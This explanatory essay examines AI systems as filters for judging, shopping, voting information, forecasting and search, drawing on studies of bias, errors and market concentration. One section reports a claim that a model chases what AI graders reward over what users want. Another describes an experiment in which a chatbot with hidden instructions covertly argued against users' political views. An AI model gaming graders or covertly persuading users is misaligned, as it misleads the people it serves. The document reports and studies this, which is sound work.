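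Some AI judges grade the same work differently when they grade it again. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), two models each graded AI agents' work on open scientific problems four times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times to 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Consistent grades aren't necessarily accurate, though. GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent on the stricter decisions, partly because it failed every submission.

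An AI judge might also prefer text that reads like its own. The proposals in *TASTE* can't reveal such a bias, because a model wrote all of them. Even a mild preference could have a large effect. Suppose a judge choosing between equally good human and AI texts picks the AI text 60% of the time, and a neutral judge would pick a particular writer's work over an AI rival 55% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives the writer a 45% chance with the biased judge. The better text then loses more often than it wins, so the writer has a reason to use AI even if it makes the work slightly worse.

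A filter that makes errors can still be useful if it can identify where they are likely. Suppose a model predicts the results of 100 experiments and gets 60 right. If it is right on 40 of the 50 predictions it makes with high confidence and on 20 of the rest, a laboratory can act on the confident predictions and run the other 50 experiments. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the laboratory has to run all 100. *SciPredict* found that leading models predict experimental results about as accurately as human experts, but can't distinguish their reliable predictions from their unreliable ones.

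### Producers adapt to the filter

Producers will supply more of whatever a filter rewards, whether or not it improves the work. Job applicants tailored their cover letters as long as employers rewarded it, and they will also learn what AI interviewers and reviewers reward. AI systems adapt in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but a model trained against automatic graders could easily learn to do this.

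When producers adapt to a filter, the harm depends on who gains from the adaptation, as in Cowgill's model. Suppose the quality of works has a standard deviation of 1, and a filter scores each work at its quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7. Producers then learn to raise their scores without changing their work.

| Who raises their score | Correlation between score and quality |
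|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.82 |
| Everyone, by the same amount | 0.82 |
| Some more than others, regardless of quality (standard deviation 1) | 0.63 |
| Better producers more, by half a point for each point of quality | 0.91 |
| Worse producers more, by half a point for each point of quality | 0.58 |

If everyone gains equally, the ranking doesn't change and producers only waste some effort. If gains vary at random, the correlation drops to 0.63. In the earlier example of a market growing from 1,000 works to 5,000, readers needed a filter with a correlation of about 0.75 to benefit, so adaptation alone could turn the readers' gain into a loss. The cover letter studies point towards the last row, since weak writers gained most.

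Adapting to a filter is harmless, and even useful, when the filter measures what buyers want. A programmer who works only to pass a thorough test still writes a program that works. Employers can make interviews more like such a test by comparing an interviewer's scores with later outcomes, as Jabarian and Henkel did with retention, and dropping questions whose answers stop predicting those outcomes. Employers learn within a month or two who has stayed, but a journal may wait years to learn which papers held up, which gives authors time to learn what its reviewers like.

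## Whether AI filtering improves people's decisions

A filter can be more accurate than its user and still not improve the user's decisions, because people ignore good advice and follow bad advice. Users' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether their decisions improve. People who search Google with and without AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its results page, are about equally satisfied, but either group might be making better decisions.

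Suppose a person picks the better of two products 70% of the time and an AI system does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 34 cases out of 100, and the AI is right in 27 of those. If the person always follows the AI, they are right 90% of the time. If they side with it in a random half of the disagreements, they are right 80% of the time. If they could always tell which of the two was right, they would be right 97% of the time.

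In the hiring experiment at micro1, recruiters who saw the AI's report chose better candidates. Evidence from other jobs is mixed. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a study in which AI helped customer service workers by giving them background on the problem they were handling, and another in which radiologists often misinterpreted what the AI told them.

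### When the answer is wrong

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and AI Overviews, on questions about the American elections of November 2026, taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in October were wrong or out of date. Some errors were harmless, but 5.9% of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

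Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that the ordinary web version gave comparable results. Across all the products, 32% of attempts to ask the same voting questions in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English.

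Whether such a tool is worth using depends on how much a person would lose by being misled. Suppose that finding a registration deadline on an official website takes ten minutes and asking a chatbot takes two. At $15 an hour, the chatbot saves $2. If 5.9% of its answers are misleading, relying on it is worthwhile only for someone who would lose less than about $34 by being misled. But if the chatbot links to the official page, checking the answer there takes another minute, which costs 25 cents and is worthwhile for anyone who would lose more than about $4. An unreliable chatbot can therefore still be useful for finding the official page, as long as people open it.

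Voting rules are difficult for a system that learns from large amounts of text to get right. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that deadlines, polling places and candidate lists differ between thousands of local jurisdictions and change at every election. Most of the text about any deadline is therefore about some other place or year. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found the same weakness when it asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found accurate answers to many of the questions, but some chatbots presented old figures as current or applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all four nations.

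The low cost of producing text adds to the problem because it changes the sources chatbots use. The *Washington Post* asked six chatbots to write voter guides for an address in every American county. They failed to give the address's congressional district in 48% of more than 3,000 guides, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) found that the errors often came from inaccurate websites that appeared to be AI-written themselves. A filter that can't tell such a site from an election office's passes its mistakes on to people who would never have visited it.

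Chatbots were more likely than search engines to challenge false claims from foreign propaganda in an August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The testers put 30 questions based on false foreign narratives to six chatbots and four search engines. A search engine returns pages that match the question, including pages that share its false premise, whereas a chatbot can answer that the premise is wrong.

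A year earlier, NewsGuard had found false claims in 35% of chatbots' answers to news prompts, up from 18% in August 2024, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The two tests used different questions, so we can't tell from them how much chatbots improved in between. In August 2026, several chatbots still repeated misinformation when Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims then circulating online, even after the charity had published corrections.

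Errors of fact are also the easiest kind to count. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got the facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that lent conspiracy theories some legitimacy. Checking the facts in such answers would not reveal these failures.

### Agents that choose for the buyer

When an AI agent does the buying, a person can no longer ignore its good advice or catch its mistakes. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what such agents choose. Each page showed eight versions of a product, such as a stapler or a washing machine, in two rows of four, and the agent had to put one in the basket.

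Some of their tests had a single right answer. The newest models at the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, almost never failed when told to stay within a budget or buy a particular colour or brand. Models were less reliable when they had to notice the better option themselves. When one of eight otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in more than 25%, compared with 87.5% for random choice. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper item about 9% of the time. These mistakes cost the buyer little, since 1% off a $20 lamp is 20 cents, and they became rarer as the differences grew.

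Position on the page had a much larger effect. Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page for each type of product, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They estimated how much each feature changed the odds of a sale. For eight equally attractive products, where an unbiased agent would choose each 12.5% of the time, their estimates imply the following.

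| Model | Most favoured position | Least favoured position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% (top row, first) | 4% (bottom row, third) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% (top row, second) | 3% (bottom row, first) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% (top row, third) | 6% (bottom row, second) |

This bias harms the buyer only when it outweighs a real difference between products. That would often happen with GPT-4.1, because moving a product from the bottom right corner to the top left multiplied its odds of being chosen over any given rival by nearly nine. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference. Replacing the web page with a plain list of product data didn't either, so the bias doesn't come from how the models read a picture.

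The agents were also less likely to buy a product marked "Sponsored" and more likely to buy one marked "Overall Pick". This protects buyers from advertisements, but not from a shop that endorses the products it most wants to sell.

Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to AI shopping agents. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description using data on competitors' sales, one rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. The product itself hadn't changed, so buyers gained nothing from the rewrite unless it described the product more accurately.

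AI agents are harder to mislead than people in some ways and easier in others. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compared 17 models with human shoppers in more than 80,000 trials. Changing the order of the products moved people's choices by 4 percentage points, ratings moved them by 5, price by 9.4 and nudges by 9.9. In some cases, the same changes moved the agents' choices by 90 points or more. A strong response to price can be right, since a perfect buyer choosing between identical products would always take the cheaper one, but a strong response to order alone is clearly a mistake. Ratings fall in between. The agents treated them as nearly decisive, although ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality, and sellers can buy fake ones.

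Both experiments gave the agent a fixed set of options, whereas *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a whole market. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, messaged the businesses' agents, compared their offers and paid. The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers when the search tool worked ideally. Their results got much worse as the market grew, which weakens the argument that agents help buyers by looking at far more options than a person would. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed of response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

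Even so, a biased agent can be better than no agent. In the earlier example, where a point of quality is worth $10, a buyer who searched alone ended up with $5.38 after counting the time spent. An agent that always took the best of ten random offers would bring the buyer about $15.40. If it took the first offer half the time and the best one otherwise, the buyer would still get about $7.70. If it took the first offer three times out of four, the buyer would get $3.85 and would do better searching alone. Businesses would meanwhile have good reason to spend money on answering faster and little reason to spend it on better food or building work.

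Each newer generation of models that Allouah and colleagues tested followed instructions more reliably and missed fewer clear bargains, but position bias did not fade in the same way. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the bias switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales in the mock shop shifted between products even though the products had not changed. Far more capable models have since replaced all of these, so the sizes of the effects are probably out of date. But order also swayed the newer models that Baig and colleagues tested as judges of research proposals in August 2026.

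### Forecasting as a test of judgement

Experiments on shopping can show that an agent is inconsistent more easily than they can show that it chooses well, because nobody can settle which office lamp, for example, is best. A forecaster has to form a judgement from a mass of public information, but events show how good that judgement was after a few weeks or months. The outcome can't be in the AI's training data because it hasn't happened yet when the AI makes its forecast.

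Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. A typical question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question a 20-point gap is about the difference between assigning 61% and 50% to the actual outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round. Their lead was 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

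The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so the summer result is consistent with a modest lead for either side, but not with a gap close to the 20 points of a year before. The best people are still ahead, with four of the ten professionals individually outscoring every bot.

The choice of bot also matters. A team of all 274 bots in the round scored 12.08 points below the professionals, so someone who relied on bots in general would have trailed the professionals by about as much as the top bots did in 2024. Public scores help buyers of forecasts find a good bot, but few other kinds of advice are scored publicly.

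Other comparisons have had similar results. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) uses a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that specialised forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions and that general models such as ChatGPT are about six months behind. The cost of forecasts has changed even more than their accuracy. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and thousands of dollars, so it makes sense only for large decisions. A shopkeeper who would save $200 by knowing whether a strike is likely would never hire them, but might well pay a few dollars for an equally good forecast.

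However, most decisions need a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if something else does. A firm deciding whether to open a second shop wants to know its profits if it opens the shop and its profits if it doesn't. The firm will do only one of these, so nobody can check the other forecast. Alexander says researchers still have to find out how well AI answers conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

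### Whether good advice erodes shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model how AI advice could improve every decision today but leave people worse off later. People who rely on the advice put less effort into learning, and that effort produces much of the knowledge they share. The earlier work on AI aggregation by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues concerned whose beliefs an AI system repeats.

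In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. An investor has to understand how shares and bonds behave, and also has to know things like when they will need the money. Each kind of knowledge is worth more to someone who has more of the other. People usually acquire both through the same effort, since an investor who reads about bonds also works out how much risk they can stand. What they learn about themselves stays private, but a little of what they learn about bonds reaches everyone else through conversation or forum answers. People ignore this benefit to others when deciding how much to study.

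An AI agent that gives people accurate advice about their own circumstances removes much of their personal reason to study. With less studying, shared knowledge stops growing and slowly goes out of date as the world changes. Studying then becomes even less rewarding, because people with little general knowledge gain less from learning about their own case.

A simplified version shows how this can turn a gain into a loss. A decision is worth 100 × G × C, where G is general knowledge, from 0 to 1, and C is how well the decision fits the person's circumstances. With the AI's advice alone, C equals the AI's accuracy. Studying closes 60% of the gap between that accuracy and 1, but the effort subtracts 20 from the decision's value. G stays at 1 while people study and falls by 10% a year when nobody does.

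| AI's accuracy | Do people study? | Value to each person at first | Value ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Yes | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| 60% | Yes | 64 | 64 |
| 70% | No | 70 | 24 |
| 90% | No | 90 | 31 |

At 70% accuracy, each person is right to stop studying, because studying would give them 68 instead of 70. But after six years everyone is worse off than they were without AI. After eleven years, switching the AI off no longer helps, because so little general knowledge remains that studying isn't worth the effort. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a similar result for their full model, in which general knowledge eventually vanishes if effort responds strongly enough to its rewards and the AI's accuracy passes a threshold. Below that threshold, there can be a range in which the outcome depends on how much knowledge society starts with.

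So the best AI for society may be less accurate than the best one available. In the example, limiting accuracy to 65% would keep people studying and give each of them 66 a year indefinitely. Acemoglu and colleagues call deliberately reducing accuracy "garbling" and work out an optimal policy for it. Such a policy would be hard to defend to a patient who got worse advice, and equally hard to enforce if a rival offered better advice. Getting better at pooling what people learn is a more appealing remedy, and in the model it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

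The evidence so far concerns the early steps of the mechanism. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies which found that activity fell on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on topics that ChatGPT covers well. Neither finding shows that anyone's decisions have got worse, and the questions people stopped asking on Stack Overflow may already have been answered there many times.

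Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same. Each person makes one choice about how much effort to put in, for private reasons, and produces general knowledge only as a by-product. In real societies, some people produce it as their main work. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, because anthropologists have argued that human longevity evolved through older women who had stopped having children and used their effort and experience to help their dependents survive. Senior doctors and teachers do something similar for their professions. Their rewards come from apprentices and reputation, which AI advice to beginners doesn't affect.

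If the model includes such people, general knowledge can't fall to zero, because some of it keeps arriving whatever beginners do. Acemoglu and colleagues accept a version of this point. When they extend the model so that AI systems generate useful data of their own, knowledge settles above zero. AI systems may already do this in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check what they discover.

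But general knowledge can still settle at a low level, even if it stays above zero. Suppose experts in the simplified example add 0.03 to G every year, with the AI at 70%. General knowledge settles at 0.3 and each person gets 21, about half of the 40 they got without AI. To bring people back to 40, the experts would have to add 0.057 a year, more than half of what society loses annually when its knowledge is complete. Robbins's objection therefore rules out total collapse, but whether it rules out serious harm depends on how much experts contribute.

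Whether AI filtering improves decisions also depends on where experts come from. Robbins wants senior practitioners with decades of accumulated judgement to audit AI systems' output and feed their corrections back into the systems. Those practitioners acquired their judgement as beginners, often by doing the junior tasks that Catalini and colleagues expect AI to take over. If beginners stop learning, the supply of experts would hold up until the present generation retires, and then shrink.

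## Whether AI filtering concentrates control over what people see

A filter that improves most people's decisions could still leave a few companies in control of what everyone reads. Concentration can mean that people see fewer sources, fewer firms choose those sources, or those firms gain more power to steer their users. These don't always occur together. One firm could send every user to different websites, ten competing firms could all rely on Wikipedia, and a firm with a billion users might still be unable to change their minds.

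### Which sources AI search shows

For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) sent Google the same set of about 12,000 real search queries in 2024 and 2025, so that any change in the results would come from Google and not from what people asked. They made the searches appear to come from different countries, covering 243 by 2025, and collected 2.8 million results. AI Overviews appeared in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. In the United States, the share of queries that produced one rose from 42% to 67%.

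Compared with the ordinary results for the same query, Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 busiest websites and less often to the rest. Their text was less varied, and more of their sources had low credibility ratings.

The result on variety is partly an artifact of how Aral and colleagues measured it. They compared the sentences within one Overview with the snippets from a whole page of search results. Sentences written to answer one question are nearly always more alike than snippets by many different authors. The credibility ratings cover only about a fifth of the sites, and the "low" group includes sites rated medium.

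The finding about little-known sites is harder to accept, because a similar study found nearly the opposite. Grossman, Liu and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025, as if from a phone in Newark, New Jersey, and reported the results in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, a paper for the July 2026 SIGIR conference. Overviews appeared on 51.5% of the queries the researchers judged most representative of real users. The table compares the sources of Overviews with those of ordinary results, and its last row comes from a separate sample of 100 queries.

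| | AI Overviews | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| Sources per query | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Sources that are among the 1,000 most popular sites | 36.5% | 37.8% |
| Queries whose top source is one of those sites | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Different sites cited across all queries | 20,678 | 18,986 |
| Similarity of sources when the same query is run twice (1 = identical) | 0.69 | 0.86 |

By these figures, Overviews draw on slightly more sites than ordinary search and put famous ones at the top less often. The two teams may disagree partly because they used different popularity rankings. Aral and colleagues also sent English queries from around the world, and Overviews may replace local sites with big international ones in countries that Grossman and colleagues didn't study. Aral and colleagues' own supplement gives some reason for doubt, because 23.3% of the sites that Overviews cited were missing from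 their list of the top million, compared with 21.2% for ordinary results. The evidence so far doesn't establish that AI search narrows the range of websites people see.

AI Overviews do change which sources appear. On average, only 18% of the sources in either an Overview or the ordinary Google results appeared in both, so two lists of nine would share fewer than three. Ordinary Google and Bing results overlap even less. The share of queries showing YouTube, which Google owns, was 17 percentage points higher in Overviews than in ordinary results. The share was 28 points lower for Reddit and about 12 points lower for both Facebook and Wikipedia. These shifts are consistent with Google favouring its own site but don't prove it, since YouTube may simply have answers to many questions.

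Both studies found that Overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary results do, but the gap Grossman and colleagues found was small. For queries about American politicians, 11.4% of the rated sources in Overviews had questionable ratings, compared with 10.6% in ordinary results. There was a larger difference in citations of congress.gov, which Overviews cited for a share of these queries 47 percentage points lower than ordinary results did. Overviews cited news sites such as Politico more often.

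As the last row of the table shows, two people who ask Google the same question are less likely to get the same sources from an Overview than from ordinary results. Adding a question mark or writing "what's" for "what is" lowers the similarity to 0.49. Fears that everyone will read the same answer therefore look overstated for now, although people who get different sources by chance still haven't chosen them.

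### How many firms do the filtering

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, according to the investment research site Sacra, which quotes an OpenAI product lead. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD study of 37 countries, reports that the share of the population visiting the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini websites each month rose from 18% to 28% in the year to January 2026. It also reports that almost everyone who uses another chatbot on the web uses one of these three as well.

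The size of ChatGPT's lead over its rivals depends heavily on the measure used. The American Bazaar reports monthly user figures from the data firm Sensor Tower. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses Similarweb's estimates of website visits, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers both apps and websites.

| What is counted | Month (2026) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
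|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | May | 46% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website visits, seven chatbots | October | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Web and app sessions, six chatbots | September | about 81% | not given | not given |

The first row understates ChatGPT's reach. Its 1.1 billion monthly users are 46% of about 2.4 billion, a total that adds up every assistant's users and so counts people once for each assistant they use. The last row is higher partly because it counts repeated use, and ChatGPT's users come back often.

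Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. Under American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The squares of the three firms' shares add up to about 3,000 in the first row and 3,950 in the second. In the third, the square of ChatGPT's share alone exceeds 6,500.

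The market is highly concentrated on these measures, but less than it was. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of visits to AI sites at about 76% in June 2025 and 53% in May 2026. Fortune (2026) cites app data showing that ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to early 2026, while Gemini and Grok gained.

Assistants may also make the wider market for finding information less concentrated, because ordinary search was nearly a monopoly. Suppose Google handles 90% of all searches, and a fifth of them move to assistants in the proportions of the table's second row. Google's share then falls to about 77%, counting Gemini. However, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, and Overviews appear on nearly four in ten American searches. On those searches Google now writes an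 answer instead of offering only a list, so its influence over each search can grow even as its share of searches falls.

A large share also means that one company's unannounced decision affects many people. Google showed overviews on 1% of the Covid queries that Aral and colleagues ran in 2024 and on 66% a year later. The researchers link the change to an executive order on online speech that Donald Trump signed in January 2025. But they collected data only in late 2024 and from late August 2025, so they can't say when Google made the change, and they have no evidence of why.

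### Whether people switch

People can easily switch assistants, but most don't. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) counts someone as a user of an app if they open it at least five times a month. By that standard, 86% of American chatbot users had one app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% had two and 3% had more. In three of the four combinations Apptopia studied, people who downloaded a second app spent more time than before in their first one. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days.

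But a sudden reason to leave can lead many people to switch AI assistants. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports, from Sensor Tower's data, that ChatGPT uninstalls in the United States peaked at about three times their usual level in March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War. Many of those users appear to have gone to Claude, whose maker had declined a partnership with the Pentagon. For five days Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT. These users were reacting to a public decision, though, and a hidden bias would not prompt them to leave.

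In Hagiu and Jullien's model, competition keeps intermediaries' directions accurate if each buyer uses one intermediary and every shop works with all of them. The Apptopia figures are consistent with the condition on buyers, but shops vary more. Huang notes that Walmart and Target have connected their stores to AI assistants, while Amazon limits AI crawlers' access to its site. If more large retailers work with only some assistants, people who use just one will see a smaller part of the market.

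Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let more people offer AI filters but have done less to broaden which filters people use. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its models this way, and its own app was one of three that accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026. But Sensor Tower put the app's share of users below 5% in May. An open model also isn't necessarily a neutral filter, because whoever hosts it can add instructions that users never see.

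### Advertising in AI answers

Payment is an obvious reason for a company to add such instructions. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and the number shown grew more than sevenfold between March and May, according to Huang. Early advertisers were mostly in shopping, software, travel and finance, where people often ask an assistant what to choose. OpenAI restricts ads in sensitive areas such as health care and gambling. Google has sold ads in AI Overviews since 2024, while Anthropic has said it will keep Claude ad-free.

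OpenAI announced that its test of advertisements in ChatGPT had reached an annual revenue rate of more than $100 million in under six weeks. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 11 cents per user a year, far too little to pay for the service. The company therefore has a strong reason to show more advertisements or charge more for them.

OpenAI says that it labels advertisements, keeps them separate from the answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. If that is true, the advertisements are more like the sponsored links beside search results than the commissions in Inderst and Ottaviani's model, which change the advice itself. Outsiders can't easily check whether advertising affects the answers, and there is little independent evidence so far.

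Some sellers try to get into the answers without paying the AI company by hiring consultants to make their pages more likely to be cited, a service known as generative engine optimisation. Grossman and colleagues doubt that it is reliable, because an Overview's sources change from one run to the next and the sources of Overviews and Gemini overlap by only 11%. Sellers also face changes they can't foresee. In one sample of sites, visits from ChatGPT fell from 448,412 to 213,345 in a single month, probably because of a change in the model, according to Search Engine Land.

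### What Spotify's playlists could do

Before AI assistants, music streaming was a good setting for measuring a curator's power, because Spotify publishes daily figures for its most popular songs. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, examined how a song's streams changed on the days when a playlist added or dropped it. A song's underlying appeal seldom jumps overnight, so a sudden change on those days probably comes from the playlist. Simply comparing songs on and off playlists would mislead, because editors choose songs they expect to succeed.

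The same researchers explain on VoxEU that being on Today's Top Hits, a list with 18.5 million followers, added about 260,000 streams a day. Songs stayed on the list for 74 days on average, which added up to almost 20 million streams, nearly a quarter of such songs' total. First place on the American New Music Friday list, which introduces unfamiliar songs, added about 14 million streams. Spotify's staff chose the songs on 24 of the 25 most-followed playlists.

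Spotify also had a motive to steer listeners toward independent labels, whose music is widely thought to cost it less than music from the three major labels. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024), in *Platform Power Struggle*, found that independent labels' share of promotion on new-music playlists rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. Spotify's own lists promoted independent songs more heavily than their later success justified, at least by the standard of the major labels' lists. That standard isn't neutral, since major labels have reasons to promote their own songs.

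Listeners may not have minded the steering. In an earlier experiment that Aguiar and colleagues cite, the radio service Pandora played more or less of each major label's music without a significant negative reaction. The steering also helped small producers at the expense of three firms that had long dominated the industry. A powerful filter can therefore widen the range of suppliers when newcomers cost it less, but it might narrow that range if a major label offered a better deal.

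### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Opinions may be harder to shift than listening habits. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with web search and other standard features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups kept the normal chatbot for those eight weeks, and then one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

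The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points.

The main obstacle was that the chatbot rarely found an opening to raise basic income, doing so in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. The estimated effect was small even among people the arguments reached, at 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity doesn't fully explain the result. A hidden argument typically took up 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

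Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas people may have seen the hidden arguments weeks before the final survey. In a side experiment about social media, the effect of a slanted chatbot fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would drop to about 0.22, still more than six times the effect of the hidden arguments.

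Users who got the hidden arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as other users. A company that tried harder to persuade users would probably change more minds but also lose more users.

The researchers tested one little-discussed policy, gave the model a deliberately restrained instruction and did not train it to persuade. Participants were paid and knew they were in a study. A determined company might have a larger effect, although opinions on a polarising issue would be harder to shift.

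The experiment is weaker evidence about commercial steering. An assistant needs an opening to make a political argument, and Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that users asked how to vote in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Someone who asks which washing machine to buy has already supplied the opening, as has someone who plays a Spotify list. The assistant can steer that person by leaving options out, without arguing for anything. Velez and colleagues did not test this kind of selection. In shopping experiments by Allouah and colleagues, moving a product on the page changed what AI agents bought.

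Answers can also favor one side without any hidden instruction. Grossman and colleagues asked 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat to slow global warming. A third of the Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers.

### Rules for the gatekeeper

The European Union's Digital Markets Act bars designated gatekeepers, including Google Search, from ranking their own services above similar ones from other firms. The act's definition of ranking covers cases where the service shows only one result, which should make the rule easier to apply to AI answers. In March 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Google was breaking this rule in ordinary search. In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google's search business, including AI Overviews, a special status that lets the authority impose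 rules on it. In January 2026 the authority proposed requirements for fair ranking and for screens where people choose a search engine.

Enforcing such rules on AI answers requires deciding how many YouTube links would be fair. Equal shares may be the wrong standard, since they left buyers worse off in de Cornière and Taylor's model.

Aral and colleagues propose measures that don't require a regulator to judge each answer. Large AI search services would publish audited figures on how often they show AI answers, which kinds of site they cite and how many claims their sources don't support. On subjects such as public health, each answer would have to display a minimum number of links to varied sources. Every significant claim would also need a citation. But an earlier experiment by Li and Aral found that citations made people trust AI answers more even when the citations were wrong, so this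 requirement could backfire unless someone checks the citations.

Velez and colleagues point out that auditors can look for covert persuasion, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. At the rate in their experiment, an auditor would need 87 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the argument at least once. An auditor who knew which subject to test could find it much faster by asking about jobs and welfare, but would also have to run each question many times, since the answers vary anyway.

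### Letting users choose their own filter

Users can already avoid an Overview by adding "-AI" to a search or opening the "Web" tab, but they have to do it every time, whereas a choice screen asks them once. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested a choice screen for search engines in a study of 2,354 American computer users. Making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points, because most of them chose Google again. When the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it. The researchers also switched some people's default to Bing, and many never changed it back. Changing the default therefore has a large effect, while a choice screen has little effect if people haven't tried the alternatives.

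New assistants also don't know the user. Velez and colleagues addressed this by asking participants who already used an AI model to have it write a description of their preferences for the new chatbot to read. A rule that made such transfers routine would reduce the advantage of the assistant people already have.

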